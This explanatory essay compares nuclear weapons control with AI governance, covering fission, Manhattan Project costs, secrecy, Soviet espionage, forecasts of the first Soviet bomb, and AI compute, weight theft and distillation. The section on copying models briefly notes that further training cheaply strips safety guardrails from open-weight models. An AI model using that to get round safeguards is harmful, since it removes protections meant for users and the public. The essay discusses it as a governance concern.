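# Nuclear weapons control as a precedent for governing AI

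## What is being compared: how nuclear weapons and advanced AI are made

Nuclear weapons draw their explosive energy from atomic nuclei. The United States built the first ones during the Second World War and dropped two on Japanese cities in August 1945. Since then, governments, scientists and campaigners have tried to limit who has such weapons, how many, and for what purpose, through secrecy, treaties, inspections, export controls and threats of retaliation. Nine countries now have them, according to Schwartz and Horowitz's *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026).

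Some people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) policy look to nuclear history for precedents. Some want an international inspectorate for AI like the nuclear one, and others want a crash programme like the one that produced the bomb. Whether either idea would work for AI depends a good deal on what goes into a bomb, what goes into an AI model, and where in each process an outsider can see or interrupt the work.

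### From fission to a bomb

In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered that uranium nuclei split into large pieces when neutrons strike them. Within weeks, Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out the basic theory of this process, called fission. Fission releases a great deal of energy for the mass involved, but a single nucleus is tiny. The philosopher Toby Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) estimates that the energy from one fission must be scaled up by more than 20 orders of magnitude for a bomb. A chain reaction can achieve this because each fission releases neutrons that can split more nuclei. If every fission sets off two more, one fission leads to about 10²¹ after about seventy generations.

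Whether the reaction grows or dies depends on how many neutrons escape. In a small lump of material, most of them leave through the surface before they hit a nucleus. A bigger lump has less surface for its volume, so a smaller share escapes. At the critical mass, each fission causes on average one more, and the reaction sustains itself. The critical mass depends on the material's shape, density and surroundings, and compressing the material lowers it. A bomb therefore keeps its material subcritical until it is fired, then pushes it well past critical before the heat can blow it apart.

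Very few materials can fuel a nuclear weapon. Uranium-235 can sustain an explosive chain reaction, but it makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot. There are two ways to make bomb material from natural uranium.

One is enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235 to a few percent for most power reactors and to about 90% for weapons. Uranium-235 and the more common uranium-238 are chemically identical, so a plant has to separate them by repeatedly exploiting their slight difference in weight. Once the material exists, the weapon is fairly simple. An explosive charge fires one piece of enriched uranium down a barrel into another.

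The other route uses a reactor, which runs a slow, controlled chain reaction in ordinary uranium. Some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium-239. Plutonium is a different element, so chemists can extract it from the used fuel, a step known as reprocessing, though they have to work by remote control because of the radiation. The hard part of this route is designing the weapon. Reactor plutonium always contains some plutonium-240, which tends to start the chain reaction too early and make the bomb fizzle. The designers at Los Alamos had to surround a ball of plutonium with shaped explosives that crush it from all sides at once, a method called implosion. Ord doubts that they would have managed it in time without three particular experts.

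Highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium are together called fissile material. Governments' later efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons were mostly attempts to control one or the other.

### Where the Manhattan Project's money went

The Manhattan Project, the US Army programme that built the bomb, pursued both routes at once. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives its spending to the end of 1945, in dollars of the time:

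| Site or item | Main purpose | Cost ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Enriching uranium | 1,188 | 63% |
| Hanford, Washington | Producing plutonium | 390 | 21% |
| Special materials | Uranium, graphite, fluorine | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico | Designing the bombs | 74 | 4% |
| Research and development | Supporting science | 70 | 4% |
| Government overhead | Administration | 37 | 2% |
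| Heavy water plants | Back-up material for reactors | 27 | 1% |
| Total | | 1,890 | 100% |

According to the historian Alex Wellerstein's *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013), some 80% of the project's money went on plants for making fissile material and 4% on Los Alamos, its best-known laboratory. Almost three-quarters of the total went on construction rather than operation. The Army bought a production system, and the bombs of 1945 were its first output.

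Employment followed the same pattern. According to Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013), which draws on a once-secret personnel report, contractors employed 125,310 people at the peak in June 1944, while Los Alamos had a couple of thousand at most. Turnover was heavy (about a fifth of Hanford's construction workers quit or lost their jobs every month), so far more people worked on the project in total. Wellerstein estimates roughly half a million up to August 1945, based on an assumed rate of turnover. Ord calculates that the whole programme cost only as much as nine days of American war spending.

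Spending is a poor measure of difficulty, though. Ord separates "insight" from "grind": the scientific work took only about 8% of the budget, but no government could have hired many more first-rate physicists at any price. The budget does show where a competent rival was likely to get stuck. German scientists were not hopelessly behind in their understanding, in Wellerstein's judgement, but Germany never got near the industrial stage.

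That bottleneck was also less permanent than it looked in 1945. During the war, American and Soviet teams gave up on enriching uranium with centrifuges. Small groups in both countries got them working soon afterwards with fairly minor changes, and by Ord's figures they were about 50 times as efficient as the alternatives. Britain and the United States held about 90% of the world's high-grade uranium ore by the end of the war, but low-grade ore is too common for anyone to monopolize.

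### Making and copying a frontier model

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Such a model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text, images or other data and produces a response. Its behaviour depends on its weights, a list of numbers that can run to a trillion or more. Developers produce the weights through a training run rather than writing them by hand. During the run, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of some text, and a computer measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. In later stages, the model attempts tasks, and the computer adjusts the weights to favour the attempts that scored well.

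The processing power this takes goes by the name of compute. Engineers have a rule of thumb for it: about six arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) per weight, per fragment of training text. Take, in round numbers, a model with a trillion weights and 20 trillion fragments of text:

6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

A single specialised chip sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 9,500 years for that. A data centre with 100,000 of these chips wired together, drawing as much electricity as a city, would need about five weeks. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, which is why people who hope to control AI compare chips to the fissile material in nuclear weapons.

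A finished model, however, is easy to copy. At two bytes per weight, a trillion weights take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive, and anyone who copies them has the model. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and nobody can recall these open-weight models once they are released. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) adds that users can cheaply remove a model's safety guardrails by training it a little further. A rival without access to the weights can still try distillation, which means training its own model on the stronger model's outputs.

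Klyman and Piliero identify one fortunate similarity between the two technologies, which is that both need finite physical inputs. A bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, and an advanced model requires chips. The similarity applies only to production. A spy who stole the plans for the Nagasaki bomb still needed a plant like Hanford to make the plutonium, while a thief who steals a model's weights needs only a few servers to run it. Controlling chips still gives some control after training, because every copy of a model needs hardware to run on, and running millions of copies takes a great deal of it. Controlling uranium gives no similar control over a finished bomb, which needs no further supply from the plant that produced its material.

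### The nuclear record in dates

Attempts at control came unevenly, often within a few years of a test or a crisis.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1938 | Hahn discovers fission in uranium |
| August 1939 | Albert Einstein signs a letter, prompted by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt of a possible bomb |
| September 1942 | General Leslie Groves takes charge of the Manhattan Project |
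| July–August 1945 | The United States tests a plutonium bomb, then destroys Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| June 1946 | The United States presents the Baruch Plan for international ownership to the United Nations |
| August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first bomb |
| December 1953 | President Eisenhower gives the "Atoms for Peace" speech |
| 1957 | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) begins work |
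| October 1962 | Cuban missile crisis |
| August 1963 | Partial Test Ban Treaty |
| 1968 | The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opens for signature; it enters into force in 1970 |
| May 1972 | First US–Soviet limits on missiles and missile defences |
| May 1974 | India tests a nuclear device; supplier states begin coordinating export controls |
| December 1987 | The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty abolishes a class of missiles |
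| July 1991 | START I cuts US and Soviet long-range arsenals |
| September 1996 | The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opens for signature; it has never entered into force |
| February 2004 | The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan confesses to selling enrichment technology |
| October 2006 | North Korea tests its first bomb |
| April 2010 | The United States and Russia sign New START |
| July 2015 | Iran accepts limits on enrichment; the United States leaves the deal in 2018 |
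| August 2019 | The United States withdraws from the INF Treaty |
| 2023 | Russia suspends New START and revokes its ratification of the test ban |
| June 2025 | Israel and the United States bomb Iranian nuclear sites |
| February 2026 | New START expires |

Nothing replaced New START, and the NPT review conference later in 2026 ended without an agreed document. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) concludes that treaties of the superpower era are unlikely to return in a world of three nuclear "peers". McNamara (2024) had already observed in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence* that the arms control analogy became popular for AI just as arms control was collapsing.

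### Who draws the comparison, and for what

People with opposite aims draw on the same history. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race for advanced AI, and in February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) collects and criticises these examples. On the side of restraint, Sam Altman, head of the AI company OpenAI, cited the IAEA as a precedent before the US Senate in May 2023, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, also proposed a similar agency. Others have narrower aims, such as Panda (2026), who in *Trust, but P(verify)* draws on the long experience of checking nuclear agreements to help check limits on AI.

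The widest survey of the research is Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. Hatz searched two scholarly databases, a preprint server and the web for works in English, then followed up their reference lists. To count, a work had to be mainly about AI risk or governance and had to draw explicitly on the nuclear domain. Hatz dropped works that talked about the analogy without engaging with a nuclear case or theory, and works that made no recommendations. That left 43, which fall into four problem areas:

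- the early development of a transformative technology, mostly the years from the discovery of fission to the failure of the Baruch Plan;
- international security and strategy, including attempts to adapt deterrence to AI;
- international institutions and agreements, with the IAEA as the favourite model and the favourite target;
- domestic safety regulation, where the parallel is with nuclear power stations and their regulators, and where the authors are the most optimistic.

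Few of these authors recommend copying a nuclear institution outright. Hatz sees three other uses for the analogy. It provides concepts, such as deterrence and stability, that help describe competition between states. It provides warnings about what failed, or about what worked for uranium but would not work for software. It also makes bold proposals respectable, because serious people in 1946 proposed handing the whole technology to an international body. Hatz argues that none of these uses requires the two technologies to be closely alike, so pointing out differences does not settle whether the comparison is useful.

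That seems right for concepts and bold proposals, but it is less convincing for warnings. We can learn about AI from the failure of the Baruch Plan only if whatever caused that failure is present again, and that is a claim of similarity. The selection of works also matters, because a search that leaves out writers who dismiss the analogy without studying a nuclear case will mostly find writers who thought the comparison worthwhile. All 43 works also draw on a single history, which nobody can rerun.

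### The case that they are too unlike

Afina and Lewis argued in June 2023, in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, that nuclear weapons and AI are very different technologies. Horowitz and Kahn (2025) give the fullest version of this argument in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, basing it on generality, excludability and strategic value.

They call AI general because it has uses across the economy, while the application of fission that matters most to states is a weapon. Klyman and Piliero argue that a country can run power reactors without making bomb material, which gives inspectors a line to enforce between civilian and military use, whereas a model that helps a chemist find a drug may also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, replies that states had to negotiate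 the nuclear line, and that most proliferation crises have been disputes about where it lay. The technology supports Röhrlich's view, because the machines that enrich uranium for a power station can also enrich it for a bomb, and France reprocesses fuel for civilian use. Drawing such a line for AI still looks harder. Governments have set numerical thresholds for general-purpose models, at 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute in the EU's AI Act and 10²⁶ in a 2023 US executive order, but these measure how much computing went into a model, not whether its uses are peaceful.

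Horowitz and Kahn say AI has no equivalent to plutonium or enriched uranium, inputs that can be kept out of others' hands. Chips come closest, but they can be smuggled, competitors will learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the number needed. Horowitz and Kahn overstate the contrast by attributing nuclear control to scarce, geographically concentrated raw materials. Uranium ore is plentiful. The scarce input was always the enrichment plant, and centrifuges made plants smaller and cheaper, so control over enrichment weakens over time, as it does with chips. Their objection still holds for copying, because controls on inputs come too late to stop someone from copying a trained model.

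Horowitz and Kahn argue that a state either has nuclear weapons or does not, and that even a crude one transforms its strategic position, while the strategic value of AI depends on how good it is. If so, nonproliferation can try to keep states from crossing a threshold, but AI policy can only delay their progress. They allow that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, could create a threshold if it gave its first owner a lasting lead. Much of the enthusiasm for nuclear precedents comes from people who expect this to happen, so part of the dispute is about how AI will develop.

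Another objection is that AI has had no event like Hiroshima to frighten governments into agreement. Röhrlich thinks this account of 1945 is too simple. Several founders of the nuclear order believed they could not stop the bomb from spreading, and the first international authority was not established until more than a decade later.

Critics also doubt the comparison's picture of danger. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, Stanford's centre for international security, proposes nuclear winter, the slow global cooling that might follow a nuclear war, as a better parallel for AI than the blast, and warns that the image of sudden attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking of the arms race. Gibbons accepts one part of the analogy, the danger of leaving enormous decisions to single individuals, whether a president with launch authority or the head of an AI company. But the harm from a released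 model comes later, through the many other people who use it. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, argue that with AI, as with the bomb, governing it at home is more urgent and should come before attempting international frameworks.

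## Secrecy, espionage and the end of the American monopoly

The first attempts to control nuclear weapons focused on controlling information. A few physicists began keeping their research secret before anyone knew whether a bomb was possible, and the US government later made this informal secrecy permanent law. Even so, the American monopoly on the bomb lasted only four years.

### Szilard's patent and the pact of 1939

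Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, five years before the discovery of fission. He patented the idea in 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. This seems an odd way to hide an invention, since patents are normally published. Wellerstein told Grace in 2014, in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, that Szilard mainly wanted attention, because a secret military patent would oblige security and technical staff to study the idea, and perhaps to pay for research. They had some reason to ignore it, since the patent assumed a reaction nobody had ever seen, in which one neutron would release several more. Grace studied Szilard for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. MIRI's summary of that study, *New report*, concludes that the patent neither kept the technology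 secret nor interested the military.

Fission supplied the missing reaction. In January 1939 Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on it quiet. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" According to *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976), a history that draws on their letters and on interviews, both men thought they were being cautious. Fermi thought a chain reaction was unlikely and that it was cautious to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it was cautious to assume that one would work.

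By mid-March the Columbia group and Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris had separately found that fission releases neutrons. Whether a chain reaction was possible depended on how many. Joliot published his group's finding. Szilard had warned him in February that a cable about secrecy might follow, but none came, and the French assumed that he had dropped the idea. Fermi reluctantly asked the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, to delay Columbia's papers. On 31 March Szilard and a fellow refugee, Victor Weisskopf, telegraphed Paris to propose that physicists still send papers to journals, to establish who had been first, but that the journals not print them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately.

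Joliot refused. He disliked secrecy on principle, and his group doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented agreement proposed, as far as they knew, by two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. If others published first, the French might also lose the money they needed for work on nuclear power. A mistaken American news report had convinced them that the main result was already public. On 22 April they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Scientists in Britain and Germany read it and wrote to their governments, and official research programmes followed in both countries.

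Weart thinks the plan very nearly succeeded. That may be generous, since it would have had to hold in four countries for years. Ord notes that Fermi, Joliot and the American physicist Robert Oppenheimer all thought of the chain reaction within about a week of one another after learning of fission.

### How the journals went quiet

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. The United States was neutral, and its government left the matter to the physicists. Szilard started with his own work. In February 1940 he asked the *Physical Review* to hold back a long paper in which he calculated that a reactor would probably run. In May he persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper predicting that reactors would make what is now called plutonium. Turner had described the easiest route to a bomb without realising it. Fermi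 lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold a measurement of how few neutrons carbon absorbs, but he agreed when a senior colleague, George Pegram, made the same request.

One important paper slipped through on 15 June 1940, when the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Berkeley about making neptunium, the step before plutonium. Protests from as far away as Britain helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin set up a proper review system. Editors sent papers on fission to Breit's committee, whose members reviewed them by post, released the harmless ones and held the rest. Authors would get credit later, with the original date. Within weeks, and with no government involvement, the committee controlled everything American physicists published on fission, about a year and a half before the country entered the war.

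Conditions were unusually good for voluntary secrecy. Nearly every important American physics paper passed through one editor's office, and France was falling to the German army as Breit wrote his letters. Szilard had seen that withholding papers would hurt young researchers more than famous ones and had suggested a fund to compensate them, but the system never solved this problem.

### Did the silence slow Germany?

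The strongest evidence for self-censorship is the carbon measurement. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many. The practical choices were graphite, which is a form of carbon, and heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen and was extremely scarce. Walther Bothe tested graphite in Germany by measuring its diffusion length, roughly how far a slow neutron drifts before an atom absorbs it. *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of wartime reactor research, gives his result as about 35 cm, against a correct value of about 50 cm. Absorption varies with the inverse square of this length, so the graphite seemed to absorb twice as many neutrons as it should:

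(50 / 35)² ≈ 2

The Germans gave up on graphite and relied on heavy water from Norway, where Allied bombers and saboteurs kept attacking the supply. In February 1944 saboteurs destroyed the last shipment on a lake ferry, as *An Early History of Heavy Water* recounts. Weart argues that Fermi's measurement could have led the Germans back to graphite, and might conceivably have changed the war.

Later work makes this less likely. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (2024) compares the German and American materials and concludes that Bothe was right about the graphite he had. American manufacturers could start from very pure petroleum coke. According to the Nuclear Museum, Szilard also worked with suppliers to identify and deal with boron, the most harmful impurity. The Germans would have learned from Fermi's figure that better graphite existed, and might then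 have looked for the impurity, but they would still have had to make purer graphite. Ord adds that Soviet physicists published a correct assessment of graphite in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and the Germans seem not to have noticed. Withholding Turner's paper also achieved little, because German physicists had the same idea by July 1940. MIRI judges that Szilard's efforts probably slowed Germany somewhat, but that this may not have mattered, since the German programme was far behind for other reasons.

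The absence of published research could also reveal a secret project. Early in 1942 Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist in military service, searched foreign journals for responses to a discovery he had published two years before. He found none, and saw that the best-known American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission. Flerov concluded that they were building a bomb and wrote to tell Stalin in April. Ord, who dates the Soviet realisation to 1940, doubts that the Americans could have prevented it. They hardly tried to hide the change. TIME reported the "voluntary censorship" and remarked that the *Physical Review* had shrunk from two issues a month to one. Soviet intelligence already had a summary of Britain's bomb research, which John Cairncross, a private secretary to a British minister, had passed to it in September 1941.

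### From compartments to "born secret"

The physicists who built this system expected it to be temporary. In the interview with Grace, Wellerstein describes its gradual handover between 1939 and 1943, from individual scientists to journals, then to civilian officials, and finally to the Army.

Under General Groves, the Army relied on compartmentalisation, meaning that people learned only what their own job required. This was meant to keep the project secret from Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union. It was also meant to stop Congress from finding out what the project cost, a prospect that worried Groves a good deal. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* adopts Wellerstein's assessment that compartmentalisation worked against the Axis and Congress but failed against the Soviet Union. The FBI and Army intelligence, which disliked each other, shared the job of catching spies.

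Groves then deliberately made a good deal of information public. Within days of the bombing of Nagasaki, the government published the Smyth Report, an official account of how the United States had enriched uranium, built reactors and made plutonium, but it left out implosion. Many thousands of people were about to leave the project and talk, so the report set the limits of what they could say. They could discuss what was in it, but risked prosecution if they went further.

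Ord thinks the Smyth Report gave the Soviet Union little, because spies had already supplied most of it. The historian Michael Gordin, whom *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* cites, thinks it was more useful than Groves supposed. Both can be right, because only a few physicists saw the intelligence files, while the thousands of engineers who joined the Soviet project needed a textbook, which the report provided. The first printing also mentioned reactor poisoning, in which by-products of fission absorb neutrons and suppress the reaction. Officials cut the sentence from the second printing, and Soviet readers who compared the two line by line learned from the cut that the problem was important.

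Congress created a new category of information, "restricted data", in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. It covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, or using that material for power, unless the new Atomic Energy Commission decided that publication was safe. Unlike ordinary classified information, restricted data is secret without an official having to mark it so, which is why people call it "born secret". On a literal reading of the law, a private citizen who works out a bomb design from library books may not share it.

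The Commission used its powers as early as 1950, when its officers burned 3,000 copies of *Scientific American* over an article on the hydrogen bomb, according to the history website Bunk. The main test came in 1979, when the government asked a federal judge in Wisconsin to stop a small political magazine, *The Progressive*, from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had no security clearance and had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. The government argued that the source of the information did not matter, and in March the judge barred publication. In September a local newspaper printed a letter from an amateur researcher containing much of the same material. The government dropped the case, and the article appeared in November. No higher court has decided whether the born-secret rule violates the constitutional right to free speech.

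### What the spies sent to Moscow

Fewer than one in a thousand of the Manhattan Project's employees spied for the Soviet Union, but some of them were very well placed. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and Communist who had taken refuge in Britain, worked at Los Alamos from August 1944. He passed on detailed documents about the implosion bomb and data on enriching uranium. Theodore Hall, the project's youngest physicist, volunteered to Soviet intelligence at 19 and independently described the same bomb. David Greenglass, a machinist at Los Alamos, supplied details of the explosive lenses that squeeze the plutonium and of the initiator, the device at the centre that starts the chain reaction. Together with other sources, including one who provided plant designs from Oak Ridge, they supplied about 10,000 pages. Most of the spies acted from political conviction. Hall said he feared that a Soviet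 Union without the bomb would face blackmail at a peace conference.

The device the Soviet Union tested on 29 August 1949 was a copy of the plutonium bomb the United States had tested in July 1945. Stalin wanted the quickest and most reliable route, and the project's leaders had reason to believe they would be executed if they failed. Because Fuchs and Hall had each supplied the design, the leaders could be fairly sure it was not an American trick.

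Historians disagree about how much time spying saved the Soviet project. David Holloway, who wrote the standard history of the project, estimates that without spying it would have produced a bomb by 1951 or 1952, two or three years later than it did. Ord reports that estimates usually range from one to two years. The upper end of that range comes from the historian Richard Rhodes and rests mainly on Soviet physicists having learned from spies in March 1943, rather than from American announcements in August 1945, that a reactor could make plutonium for a bomb. They might have thought of this themselves before 1945, since American, German and British physicists had all done so by early 1941. The Soviet project also had only about 20 scientists in 1943, so it could not do much with the information.

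Gordin doubts that espionage saved the Soviets any time, because their scientists checked everything so laboriously, but he accepts that it removed a lot of uncertainty. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* counters that checking a design is normally quicker than inventing one. It adds that certainty was valuable in itself, because Stalin backed North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950 partly in the belief that his bomb would keep the Americans out.

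### Uranium and factories

By October 1945 the Soviet Union had a very detailed description of the implosion bomb, but it took almost four more years to test one. It spent much of that time finding uranium and building the plants. Its first experimental reactor did not start until December 1946. The reactor near Chelyabinsk that made the plutonium for the test followed in June 1948. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* identifies this reactor as Plant A.

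Britain and the United States controlled most of the world's rich uranium ore and could use ore that was at least half uranium, while the Soviet Union often had to work with ore that was 1 or 2% uranium. That was enough to feed a plutonium reactor, but enriching uranium for the simpler gun-type bomb would have taken longer and cost more. The leaked plutonium design therefore made the embargo on ore less effective. The Soviet Union also seized uranium in Germany in 1945, and its chief scientist, Igor Kurchatov, estimated that this brought its first plutonium reactor forward by about a year.

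### Forecasting the first Soviet bomb

In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime science, told the Secretary of War that any country with good scientists and engineers could reach the current American position in three or four years. The Americans were then about ten months from a test, so the estimate implied a Soviet bomb in 1948 or 1949. Groves told a government committee in May 1945 that twenty years was more likely. The CERN Courier describes how a group of project scientists in Chicago, including Szilard and James Franck, argued that the ideas behind the bomb could not stay secret. Their Franck Report of June 1945 estimated that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The CIA's dates come from Steury (2005), *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*.

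| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Soviet bomb expected | Error against August 1949 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant | September 1944 | Mid-1948 to mid-1949 | Up to a year early |
| Groves | May 1945 | About 1965 | 16 years late |
| Franck Report | June 1945 | 1948–49 | Up to a year early |
| CIA | October 1946 | 1950–53 | A few months to four years late |
| CIA | 24 August 1949 | Mid-1953 most likely, mid-1950 at the earliest | About four years late |

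The CIA issued its last forecast five days before the Soviet test. Over three years its forecasts had become more precise but less accurate, mainly because its analysts trusted pre-war geological surveys that showed little uranium in the Soviet Union. They had good evidence to the contrary. In January 1947 a source at a chemical works in Soviet-occupied Germany reported that the works was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the entire United States made three to five tons a year. Calcium of that purity was needed on such a scale only to produce uranium metal, and this much could yield 60 tons of uranium a month. The analysts saw that the shipments pointed to two large plutonium reactors, but reasoned that the Soviet Union did not have the ore to run them.

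The scientists' forecast may have been accurate partly by luck, because they did not know about the spies. Holloway estimates that without spies the Soviet Union would have tested in 1951 or 1952. The scientists' forecast would then have been two or three years too early and the CIA's 1946 forecast accurate, while Groves's would still have been badly wrong.

Groves was also the most influential of them. He won arguments by pointing out that his opponents had not seen the secret evidence, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of early attempts to control the bomb. His secrecy rules kept Bush, Conant and Szilard from pressing their case, and President Truman came to believe that the American monopoly would last a long time. The same rules kept the armed forces from knowing how many bombs they had. A January 1946 plan to attack 17 Soviet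 cities called for 196 bombs, half of them in reserve, but the United States had only about seven at the end of that year.

### Would secrecy work for AI?

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that secrecy gives great power to whoever controls the information and makes an organisation worse at thinking. They advise governments to be careful about making more areas secret, and to include technical experts and a range of other views in their decisions. They concede that secrecy can also help diplomacy, as it did when President Nixon opened relations with China. A secret AI project could fail in the way they describe, because nobody could contradict the people best placed to predict what rivals could do.

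One hope for such a project is that it could build up a lead and use that time for safety research just before its systems became dangerous. Ord argues that the nuclear record counts against this. He expects key ideas to reach rivals within two months to two years, even with security as tight as at Los Alamos. That would leave almost no time for safety research at the end, so it has to proceed alongside the rest of the project's work.

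The Soviet case supports only part of that argument. Ideas leaked quickly, but the Soviets took four more years to build a bomb because they lacked the plants. An AI developer short of chips could likewise know exactly how a rival trained a model and be unable to repeat it. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that spying matters less if progress comes mainly from making models larger, and more if it comes from a few clever insights. It also suggests that spies probably can't steal a good researcher's sense of which problems are worth trying. The paper still argues that people who worry about AI safety should oppose espionage whichever side gains, because spying narrows leads and makes rivals more hostile, both of which tend to encourage developers to cut corners. But it notes that secrecy may leave fewer people able to study how AI systems work and what could go wrong with them.

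Some researchers want to restrict the ideas themselves. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) starts from a proposed international halt to the development of superintelligence. Controlling chips would not be enough, because better algorithms get more out of existing chips. The paper lists 28 ways to check for forbidden research, including rewards for whistleblowers and auditors inside AI companies. Another is official review before publication, which has precedents in born-secret law and a 1951 act that lets the US government block the publication of patents.

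The obstacles are larger than the ones Breit faced. Scher cites a finding that about half of the new methods in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 were developed with no more computing power than eight high-end chips provide. Inspectors have no reliable way to find clusters that small. The relevant researchers probably number in the tens of thousands, and AI systems may soon do much of the work themselves. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would still cut frontier research to between 1 and 10% of its former level, but calls the figure speculative.

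Wellerstein has suggested that secrecy might suit a scientific field if outsiders are unlikely to rediscover the information, its harmful uses are large compared with its benefits, and control is feasible. AI algorithms fit the first condition poorly because competing companies are looking for the same improvements with much the same tools. The *Progressive* case showed that a ban achieves little once an outsider can work out the answer. The better argument for Scher's approach is that rediscovery would be slower if a halt also removed most of the money and computing power from the field.

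### Stolen weights and copied answers

Stealing a finished model differs from stealing an idea because the model's weights are bulky. Scher describes algorithmic secrets as often small pieces of knowledge, and an employee can carry one out in memory. The 10,000 pages that reached Moscow would fill about 30 megabytes as plain text, while a trillion-weight model takes up two terabytes, more than 60,000 times as much. A thief could copy the model in about four and a half hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. If the developer limited outgoing traffic to one megabyte per second, the theft would take 23 days, and guards would have a fair chance of noticing. Such a limit does not stop an insider who can reach the machines with a portable drive, and Scher expects company security to fail against a well-resourced state.

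Distillation requires no break-in, because it trains a model on a stronger model's answers. In 2026 Americans accused several Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale. Anthropic, a US developer, named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February and said they had used thousands of fraudulent accounts. The United States could keep its bombs in guarded stores, but an AI company makes money by answering strangers' questions, and competitors can train on the answers. The company can close suspicious accounts or show less of a model's reasoning, though this makes the service somewhat worse for honest customers. It is hard to say how much distillation has helped Chinese developers, because their own research and published methods would also narrow the gap.

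That gap is small by nuclear standards. Scher estimates that the knowledge available from the open-source community is perhaps several months behind the frontier, and Chinese companies release many of the strongest open-weight models. The United States was the only country with fission bombs for four years, and the only one with hydrogen bombs for between one and three years, depending on which Soviet test counts as the first Soviet hydrogen bomb.

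## Scientists as advisers, dissenters and go-betweens

Some of the physicists who built the bomb saw that the American monopoly would be short, and they tried to get governments to plan for its end. They first advised wartime leaders in secret, and later lobbied Congress, argued from official posts and met their Soviet counterparts in private.

### Bohr's approach to Roosevelt and Churchill

Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist who proposed the first quantum model of the atom, escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943. The British flew him to England and told him about the Manhattan Project. He had close friends among Soviet physicists. He expected the wartime alliance to break down after victory and an arms race to follow.

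Bohr wanted Roosevelt, or someone with his authority, to talk privately to Stalin about sharing control of the bomb before it was built and could be used as a threat. *Bohr Letter to UN* (Bohr, 1950) quotes his memorandum of July 1944, in which he warned that any temporary advantage might be "outweighed by a perpetual menace to human security". In a second memorandum, in March 1945, he wrote that every major industrial and military plant would have to be open to international control, and that a standing committee of experts would keep the rules up to date.

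Bohr reached both Roosevelt and Churchill. Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice, put Bohr's idea to Roosevelt early in 1944 and came back with encouragement. Churchill's meeting with Bohr that spring went badly, because Churchill spent it bickering with his science adviser, Lord Cherwell, and Bohr could hardly speak. Roosevelt gave Bohr a long and friendly hearing in late August. Three weeks later the two leaders met at Roosevelt's home in New York State. *Hyde Park Aide-Mémoire* (Roosevelt and Churchill, 1944) rejected "the suggestion that the world should be informed" and ordered enquiries to make sure that Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians.

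Oppenheimer, whose account of Bohr's mission appeared in The New York Review of Books, thought Roosevelt and Churchill had misunderstood Bohr, who had proposed telling Stalin about the bomb, not the world. On 22 September Roosevelt asked Vannevar Bush whether anyone trusted Bohr and how Frankfurter knew about the project. The two leaders' officials understood Bohr no better. *Bush's Memo of Conference* (Bush, 1944) summarises his plan as disclosing the bomb at once, using it to threaten Germany and letting Britain and America keep the peace with it, which is close to the opposite of what he wanted. Bush feared that too close a partnership with Britain would damage relations with the Soviet Union, but he did not say so because Cherwell was in the room.

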